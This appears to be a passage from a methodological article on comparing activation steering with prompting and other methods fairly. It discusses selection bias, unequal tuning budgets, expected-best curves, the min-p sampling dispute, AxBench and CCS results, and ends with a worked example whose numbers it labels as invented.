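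*Sweep Less, Steer More* tests a way to pick the layer from the training activations alone. It uses d′, the measure from Braun's thesis of how well the two groups of training activations separate along the steering vector. The researcher calculates d′ at every layer and steers only at the layer with the highest value, or at the top three. The study compared this rule with a full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths, on five behaviours and three models, including the 2026 model Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that the rule recovered.

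| Test and source of the vector | Highest-d′ layer (5 runs) | Best of three highest (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Written replies, average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Written replies, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Written replies, last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

The rule is therefore weaker for written replies only with some methods of building the vector. With vectors from the last token of the reply, even the best of three layers scored far below the best layer overall on three of the five behaviours in Qwen3.5-9B. For sycophancy, the scores were 0.52 and 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 1. The other rows also include failures that the medians don't show. With vectors from the last token of the prompt, the highest-d′ layer in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.44 for hallucination, while the best layer scored 0.97.

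The comparison may somewhat understate how well the rule works. *Sweep Less, Steer More* describes the best layer as the one with the highest validation score. The best layer and the best of three had different test scores in 34 of the 60 comparisons, and the best layer scored higher in all 34, including seven where the gap was only one or two points. A layer chosen on 32 or 50 validation items should sometimes lose on the test items, so the published "best" scores look more like the highest test scores. If so, selection bias inflates them, and the highest-d′ layer recovers more of the real improvement than the table shows.

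The rule still requires a selection set. In the study, the strength was chosen on validation data, and in the version with three layers, so was the layer.

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from a similar rule. It tested rules for choosing a layer on six personality-related tasks and five models, with the steering strength fixed at 1. One rule scores each layer by how much of the variation along the steering vector lies between the two groups of activations. This ranks layers in the same order as d′ if both use the same activations. Steering at the highest-scoring layer beat steering at a randomly chosen layer on only two of the five models. On Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered the average probability of the intended answer from 64.3% without steering to 61.1%. *Sweep Less, Steer More* chose among five strengths, which could make up for a layer that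 responds badly at strength 1. This may explain part of the disagreement.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a different rule for choosing layers. At each layer, they take the difference in activations for each training pair and measure the total length of the shortest network connecting these differences. They then steer at the layers where this length is greatest. An earlier rule, LayerNavigator, adds two measures: how far apart the groups are and how well the differences agree in direction. When steering one, two or three layers at once, they reported that their rule beat LayerNavigator in 10 comparisons, lost in 4 and tied in 1.

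That count matches the results of a variant that first scales every difference to the same length. The standard version won 7 comparisons, lost 7 and tied 1. The highlighted improvements come from both versions. A rule that needs no sweep can therefore still involve selection if researchers try two versions and decide which to emphasise after seeing the results.

The strength can also be learned during training. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust the vector and its strength together at each training step so that the model's replies express a concept. The usual method trains the vector first, then tries a range of strengths on hundreds of generated replies per vector. The table compares the two methods' average scores on AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, for the same two training objectives.

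| Training objective and model | Strength chosen afterwards | Strength learned with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example replies, Gemma-2-2B | 0.663 | 0.736 |
| Imitating example replies, Gemma-2-9B | 0.788 | 0.821 |
| Imitating example replies, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.798 | 0.919 |
| Preferring one reply to another, Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 0.769 |
| Preferring one reply to another, Gemma-2-9B | 0.892 | 0.886 |
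| Preferring one reply to another, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.947 | 0.982 |

Learning the strength did better in five of the six comparisons and slightly worse in one. The older Gemma scores come from another paper, so differences in training may account for some of the smaller gaps. Bao and colleagues still had to tune the learning rates and starting sizes on three development concepts. They did this once per layer of a model rather than once per vector, so it adds little work when there are 500 concepts to test. They fixed the layers in advance, and their method does not apply to vectors made from a difference of means.

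For those vectors, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests a way to shorten the search. The researcher first finds the largest strength before the model's output clearly breaks down, for instance with nearly all the probability going to a few tokens. This step needs no labelled answers. The researcher then picks the strength below that limit at which the output expresses the concept most, without worsening the model's ordinary predictions by more than a set amount.

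### Too few labels to split, or too few to choose well

Choosing a setting and scoring it on the same items inflates the score, even when labelled data is scarce. Some researchers object that they have too little data to hold any back. With 50 items, a 25/25 split does give a 95% interval of about ±18 points near 70% accuracy, which is of little use. Using all 50 items for both steps narrows the interval, but centres it on the inflated score.

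Five-fold cross-validation is a better option because each round uses 40 items to choose the setting and the other 10 to test it, so all 50 contribute to the score. The interval is roughly ±13 points, perhaps a little wider because the rounds share most of their selection items. A researcher can also choose the setting on other tasks, as Bao and colleagues did with their development concepts, and use all 50 items for testing. This assumes that a setting that works on the other tasks also works reasonably well on the new one.

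A small selection set can also lead to a bad choice, as Perez and colleagues found when they chose prompts using five examples. Held-out selection makes the reported score accurate for the chosen setting, but it cannot fix a bad choice.

How much a poor choice costs depends on the gap between the settings. For two settings, Berman and colleagues give the average loss as

expected loss = gap × Φ(−gap / standard error of the difference)

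Suppose two settings differ by 3 points and disagree on 10% of items. Choosing between them on 50 items loses 0.75 points on average, compared with 0.37 on 150 items. Whatever the gap between the settings, the expected loss never exceeds 0.17 standard errors of the difference, or about 0.8 points on 50 items in this example, because a larger gap is easier to detect and a smaller one loses less if the choice is wrong. Losses can be larger with more settings. In the table for 150 items, choosing on 50 of them gave up 1.7 of the possible 6.2 points.

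A paper can show near-ties by reporting the runner-up's score as well as the winner's. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) chose layers using 20 held-out prompts per trait. On a Qwen model, layer 14 scored 0.589 and layer 16 scored 0.561, a difference described in the paper as weak. Readers can see that the data do not establish layer 14 as the better choice, and that picking the wrong one would probably make little difference. A later test on a different task, which was not used to choose the layers, also favoured the chosen layers for all four models.

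### Using the same test set again

A field can overuse a test set even if every researcher uses it only once. Suppose 20 groups each test one new method on the same 50 questions, and all the methods are equally good, with accuracies near 70% and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. The best published score will be about 5 points too high on average. With 5,000 questions, the excess would be about half a point. If later groups copy and adjust the methods that scored well, luck on those questions can carry over from one paper to the next.

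Image recognition, where researchers have long reused the same test sets, offers some reassurance. When researchers collected new test images, accuracy fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), accuracy fell mainly because the new images differed from the old ones, not because models had adapted to the old test sets. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews such studies and notes that improvements on the original images largely carried over to the new ones. It also cites an analysis of machine-learning competitions that found little substantial overfitting.

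This evidence does not transfer well to small steering tests. The two image test sets have at least 10,000 images each. At 90% accuracy, a score on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.3 points. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, even the best score among 1,000 equally accurate models would be less than half a point too high. Panickssery and colleagues tested on only 50 questions per behaviour. Three years later, *Sweep Less, Steer More* took its multiple-choice questions from the same datasets and also tested on 50.

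New questions avoid the bias that has built up in old ones, but they may also be easier or harder, as the new images were. A researcher who writes a new test set should therefore also run the earlier methods on it, with their published settings, rather than compare scores from different test sets.

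## What makes a comparison between methods fair?

A comparison is unfair if one method had far more tuning than the other, even when both are scored on held-out test items. A researcher who tries a new method at 200 settings and the baseline at one will usually find that the new method scores higher, even if the two are equally good.

Suppose two methods each have settings with an average accuracy of 60% and a true spread of 4 points. The researcher scores 200 settings of the new method on 100 selection items, with a correlation of 0.8 between the settings' errors, but runs the baseline at only one setting. By the earlier formulas, the winning setting is truly 9.6 points better than the average one, and its selection score is another 2.9 points too high. A separate test set corrects the 2.9-point overestimate, but the 9.6-point advantage remains. The chosen setting does beat the baseline's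 single setting, but the baseline has equally good settings that the researcher didn't search for.

Trying ten settings of the baseline would raise its score by 5.4 points and remove more than half of the false lead. The lead is also smaller if the baseline uses a default that earlier researchers tuned well. But a default can work poorly on a new model, as the usual number of attention heads for function vectors did on Mistral 7B.

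### Expected-best curves

Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best validation score a method can be expected to reach after n tries, for every n up to the number of settings tried. The researcher needs no extra runs, only the scores from the sweep:

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

The sum runs over the distinct scores v in the sweep, and P is the share of settings whose score V meets the condition. Yauney and Mimno's random baseline uses the same calculation, but with scores from random guessing instead of scores from the sweep.

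Suppose five steering settings score 45, 50, 60, 70 and 80% on a selection set, and five prompts score 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70%. For n = 2, the weights from the lowest score to the highest are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so steering's expected best score is 68.2%.

| Settings tried (n) | Steering | Prompting | Steering, unbiased | Prompting, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 66.0 |
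| 2 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 75.8 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 70.0 |

Prompting does better when each method gets one try, and steering does better when each gets two or more. A paper that compared five steering settings with one prompt would report an average lead of about 14 points for steering, although that lead never exceeds 10 when both methods get the same number of tries.

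The last two columns correct a flaw in the formula, which allows the same setting to come up more than once among the n tries and so makes the expected best score too low. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimate is biased, found that its bootstrap intervals are poor, and derived an unbiased alternative. Each unbiased value in the table is the average best score over all possible groups of n different settings.

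In one case study, Dodge and colleagues tried logistic regression and a small neural network at 50 random settings each for classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten tries, and the network was better beyond that. In another, they compared three ways of representing words and measured the budget in training time. One was best below two hours, another between about six hours and a day, and the third at ten days.

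The formula assumes that researchers draw settings at random, so it doesn't describe someone who adjusts a prompt by hand after each result, because later tries depend on earlier ones. The curve also depends on the range of settings in the sweep. Adding 50 steering strengths that are far too large would lower steering's curve without changing its best setting, so a fair comparison needs sensible ranges for both methods. Because the curve is computed from the scores used to select settings, it contains selection bias and cannot replace a test score for the chosen setting.

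### Min-p sampling

The dispute over min-p, a rule for choosing a model's next token at random, is a well-documented example of unequal tuning. Min-p discards every token whose probability is less than a fraction p of the most likely token's. Older rules keep a fixed number of tokens (top-k), keep the most likely tokens up to a total probability (top-p), or discard none (basic sampling). The 2024 paper that introduced min-p reported better results with it than with the older rules, and was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

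Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reran one of the original min-p paper's benchmarks, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with equal budgets. They tested min-p, top-p and top-k at 31 temperatures and six values of each rule's own parameter, for 186 settings per rule. Basic sampling has no parameter besides temperature, so it had 31 settings. They averaged each setting's score over three random seeds. For each N from 1 to 100, they then drew N settings per rule at random, recorded the best score, and averaged it over 150 repetitions. This procedure estimates the expected-best curve by simulation.

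Min-p matched the other rules or did slightly worse. Its developers replied that the prompt format in this test, taken from their own public notebook, was meant only for Llama models. With the standard format, min-p scored higher for 2 of 12 models and the results were otherwise nearly the same.

In the original tests with a judge model, min-p had about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as basic sampling, yet it often failed to win. The published win rates against a common opponent were 52.01% for min-p, the higher of its two scores, and 50.07% for top-p, the lower of its two scores. This gap of 1.9 points shrinks to 1.6 if the higher score is used for both methods and to 0.07 if the lower score is used for both, so the result depends mostly on which value of p the researcher picks.

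A poor setting for the baseline also affected the tests with human raters. The original paper pooled all conditions into one significance test. In some of those conditions, top-p ran at a value that Schaeffer and colleagues consider badly chosen and that the developers later changed. In the other conditions, min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, but in only one after correcting for the 12 tests.

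The equal-budget sweep tests only part of what is in dispute. It takes each rule's best score over all temperatures, which probably comes from a low temperature in most cases. The rules differ little at low temperatures, and min-p's claimed advantage is at high ones. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the original data are weak evidence of some benefit at high temperatures, though the output is worse than any of the rules produces at ordinary temperatures. They also say that more research is needed before concluding that all the rules perform equally well after equal tuning.

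### AxBench

The most widely used comparison of steering with other methods is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tests steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks. It covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Methods that learn from examples had 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

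For each concept, the model answers ten ordinary instructions while steered towards the concept at 14 strengths. Five of the instructions are used to choose the strength, and the other five to score it. As in Yang and colleagues' study, the score is the harmonic mean of a judge model's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, each from 0 to 2. For prompting, a language model writes one prompt per concept.

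| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| SFT (full fine-tuning, 20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | not run | not run | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small addition to the weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
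| ReFT-r1 (trained steering direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean (difference of means) | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting doesn't use a layer, but its scores differ slightly between columns for the same model because each layer has its own list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break activations down into many separate directions, called features. Steering with a sparse autoencoder means adding the direction of a single feature to the activations.

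Unequal tuning cannot explain why prompting won, because the steering methods had 14 tries per concept and prompting had one. Steering did have disadvantages. Wu and colleagues chose among the 14 strengths using only five instructions, and they steered at layers for which sparse autoencoders were available, not the layers where steering worked best. A better layer might narrow the gap, since ReFT-r1 scored much higher at the earlier layer of both models. But on the 9B model, even its higher score would have to rise by 70% to match prompting.

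Later papers report higher scores for steering. For example, steering with Bao and colleagues' learned strengths scored slightly above the prompting score in the table on Gemma-2-2B but well below it on Gemma-2-9B.

The sparse autoencoder result may partly reflect a badly tuned baseline. Wu and colleagues had blamed poor feature labels for part of the weak performance. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and reported scores close to those of LoRA. But LoRA is still far behind prompting in the table. Supervised selection also uses labelled examples, so the fair comparison is with other methods that learn from labels.

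### A lead at shared defaults

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called CCS and reported its results at three levels of tuning. CCS starts from the difference between a concept's mean activation and the average over all concepts. It keeps only the part of this difference that lies along k directions in which the target concept's activations vary a lot and those of other concepts vary little. This is meant to remove incidental features, such as topic or writing style, that an ordinary difference of means would also add to the output. A weight r controls how strongly CCS avoids directions in which the other concepts vary.

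CCS was compared with six steering methods on three models and four benchmarks (AxBench, truthfulness, personality traits and emotions). This makes 12 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

| Tuning of CCS | Comparisons in which it beat all six methods | AxBench score, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| k and r chosen per concept | 12 of 12 | 0.84 |
| k = 32, r chosen per concept | 11 of 12 | 0.82 |
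| k = 32 and r = 1 throughout | 10 of 12 | 0.70 |

On AxBench, the winning settings include six values of k and 14 of r. If Xenos and colleagues tried every pair at all 11 strengths, fully tuned CCS had over 900 settings per concept, while the difference of means had 11. CCS with fixed k and r also has 11, so the last row is the fairest comparison. CCS still leads there, with 0.70 against 0.48 for the difference of means and 0.53 for the best older method. Tuning k and r for each concept adds 0.14, some of which may be luck. If Xenos and colleagues picked the shared values after seeing the sweep, a little selection bias remains, but choosing one pair for all concepts leaves far less room for luck than choosing a separate pair for each.

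They chose k and r by cross-validation, but on AxBench they reported scores at the highest-scoring strength without holding out any prompts. This inflates the scores of all the steering methods, probably by similar amounts when they try the same strengths for each method.

The comparison with prompting is less balanced because the prompt had one fixed wording. Prompting won on AxBench for all three models despite this disadvantage, with scores of 0.97 to 1.05, so that result is convincing. Tuned CCS won on the other three benchmarks, sometimes narrowly. For personality traits on Qwen3-8B, it scored 86.3 against 85.8 for prompting, but only 84.2 at the shared defaults. On TruthfulQA, the prompt lowered Gemma's score from 79.5 to 71.9, which suggests that the wording was bad. Testing a few more wordings would have made a CCS win on that benchmark more informative.

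### How many settings win?

The best setting in a sweep can beat a baseline even when most of the other settings do worse than the baseline. Deshpande and colleagues trained one detector of bad model behaviour on examples generated by steering and another on examples generated by prompting. They compared the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad reply higher than a randomly chosen good one.

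The best steering setting beat prompting on three of four concepts. But of the 112 settings that steered all layers at once, only 29 beat prompting.

| Concept | Settings that beat prompting |
|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness to a source text | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0 of 28 |

The "three of four" result counts hallucination as a win for steering, but only two of 28 settings beat prompting, which could easily be luck. The evidence for unfaithfulness is much better. Deshpande and colleagues also tested steering single layers for unfaithfulness with one method, at four layers and six strengths, and 12 of the 24 settings beat prompting. The best single-layer AUROC was 0.692, almost the same as the 0.697 for steering all layers.

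Twelve wins in 24 comparisons are still weaker evidence than they seem, because all 24 use the same prompting run. An unusually good or bad run would bias every comparison in the same direction, making steering's share of wins too low or too high. Several prompting runs would show how much this matters.

The share of winning settings also depends on which settings the sweep includes. Deshpande and colleagues left out the weakest strengths in the all-layer test, and including them would probably have lowered the share. A careful user would choose a setting using the selection data rather than at random, so papers should report that setting's test result along with the share of wins.

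### The metric is also a choice

A researcher who tries several metrics and reports only the most favourable one is selecting a result, just as if they had reported only the best layer or steering strength. If two methods are equally good and three metrics have independent errors, a given method has an 87.5% chance of scoring higher on at least one metric. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers that chance, but they can also measure different things. For example, when Panickssery and colleagues steered a model away from corrigibility, the steering had a large effect on its multiple-choice answers but little effect on its written replies.

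In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of methods depended on the task. The difference of means had the highest average AUROC for detecting whether a text contains a concept (0.942, against 0.929 for prompting), but it scored only about a quarter as much as prompting for steering. Linear classifiers had almost the same AUROC for detection (0.940) and scored only 0.098 out of 2 for steering. A paper that measured only detection could have presented either method as the best way to work with concepts.

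A fair comparison also depends on how the metric treats side effects. For personality traits and emotions, Xenos and colleagues counted only steering strengths at which fluency and relevance were both at least 85 out of 100, then repeated the analysis with other thresholds. For personality traits at a threshold of 85, CCS improved on the unsteered model by an average of 29%, compared with 24% for Linear-AcT, the best older method. At 90, the improvement was 17% for CCS and 25% for Linear-AcT. The comparison at 90 is not quite even, because Linear-AcT had no acceptable strength for one trait on one model, and its average leaves that trait out. For emotions, CCS led at every threshold.

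CCS's lead on AxBench also shrank under stricter quality requirements. With no quality threshold, CCS improved on the unsteered model by 404%, about twice as much as the next method. When both quality ratings had to reach 1.6 out of 2, CCS improved by 91% and the runner-up by 87%, though only 11 of the 50 concepts remained. So CCS is clearly better at making a concept appear, but there is little evidence that it is better for users who can't accept any loss of quality.

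Two papers that use the same benchmark may measure slightly different things. On Gemma-2-9B, the difference-of-means method scored at most 0.32 in Wu and colleagues' tests and 0.48 in those of Xenos and colleagues. The latter used 50 concepts, a different judge model, another layer and longer replies. Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper can therefore give a new method a false lead of 0.16, even without any tuning.

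### In defence of peak scores

Researchers have good reasons to report the best score a method can reach. Nobody knows the right defaults for a new method, so testing it at an arbitrary setting could make a good method look useless. The best score also shows whether the method can work at all. A low best score is especially informative. For example, Da Silva and colleagues searched up to thousands of settings, and function vectors still failed in many models.

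People who use a method will tune it too, but they may not tune it as much. A user of CCS who keeps the shared defaults should expect about 0.70 on Gemma-2-9B, not the tuned score of 0.84. An expected-best curve lets readers find the expected score for their own tuning budget.

A method's peak score on separate test items supports the claim that the method can work. To claim that it works better than a baseline, researchers also need the baseline's peak score from a comparable search.

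People can disagree about what to equalise, because no single budget accounts for every difference between methods. Twenty steering runs and twenty prompts are the same number of tries, but a method with three parameters may need more tries than a method with one. Writing a good prompt can take more human effort than running a sweep, while steering requires access to the model's activations. Researchers can report the number of settings, labelled examples and computing time used for each method, and check whether the best method changes depending on which of these they equalise.

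### A worked comparison

All numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants a model to decline questions that a given passage cannot answer and still answer the rest. Half of the questions are unanswerable. The model gets a question right if it declines an unanswerable one or correctly answers an answerable one. The unsteered model gets 41% of the test questions right.

Before running anything, the researcher sets aside 100 selection items and 300 test items, then fixes the metric and a budget of 20 settings per method. Both methods use the same separate pool of labelled examples, steering to fit its vector and the in-context method for its demonstrations. The tables show the percentage correct on the selection items for every setting tried.

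| Steering layer | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41 | 44 | 49 | 38 |
| 12 | 45 | 55 | 66 | 47 |
| 16 | 48 | 61 | **72** | 52 |
| 20 | 46 | 57 | 69 | 50 |
| 24 | 42 | 46 | 51 | 43 |

| Prompt wording | No demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 61 | 64 | 65 |
| B | 58 | 63 | 67 | 66 |
| C | 52 | 60 | 63 | 64 |
| D | 60 | 65 | 68 | **70** |
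| E | 57 | 62 | 66 | 67 |

Steering would lead by 17 points if its best setting were compared with the prompt that uses wording A and no demonstrations. With equal budgets, it leads by 2 points on the selection items. The unbiased expected-best scores show how the comparison changes with the budget.

| Settings tried | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1 | 62.7 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
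| 20 | 72.0 | 70.0 |

The researcher now fixes the two winning settings and runs each five times on the 300 test items. Each run uses a new random draw from the pool, which gives a new vector for steering and new demonstrations for prompting.

| Run | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 67.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 71.7 | 66.0 | +5.7 |
| 4 | 67.3 | 68.7 | −1.3 |
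| 5 | 68.7 | 66.7 | +2.0 |
| Average | 68.6 | 67.3 | +1.3 |

Both averages are about 3 points below the selection scores, as one would expect from selection bias. To calculate a paired interval, the researcher averages the five results on each item for each method and subtracts one average from the other. These 300 differences have a standard deviation of 42 points, so the choice of items contributes a standard error of 42/√300 = 2.4 points. The differences between runs have a standard deviation of 3.0 points and contribute 3.0/√5 = 1.3. Together they give

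standard error = √(2.4² + 1.3²) ≈ 2.8 points

The 95% interval for steering's lead runs from about −4 to +7 points. It is slightly too wide because both parts include some of the same chance variation.

The average also hides the fact that each method does better on one half of the test. Steering scores 84% on unanswerable questions, compared with 72% for prompting. It scores 53% on answerable ones, compared with 63% for prompting, because the steered model declines too often. A paper that tested only the target behaviour would have reported a 12-point advantage for steering.

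The researcher can claim that both methods improve this model's accuracy on questions of this type by more than 25 points. The data are compatible with a lead of up to 7 points for steering or 4 for prompting, so the researcher cannot claim that either method is better overall or that the two are equally good. Detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% power would take roughly 20 runs and 2,500 test items.

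The sweep also suggests that prompting is the safer choice for someone who can try only a few settings. This holds for the ranges in the tables, and a researcher who already knew to steer near layer 16 would need fewer tries. Claims about other behaviours or models would require repeating the comparison on several of each.
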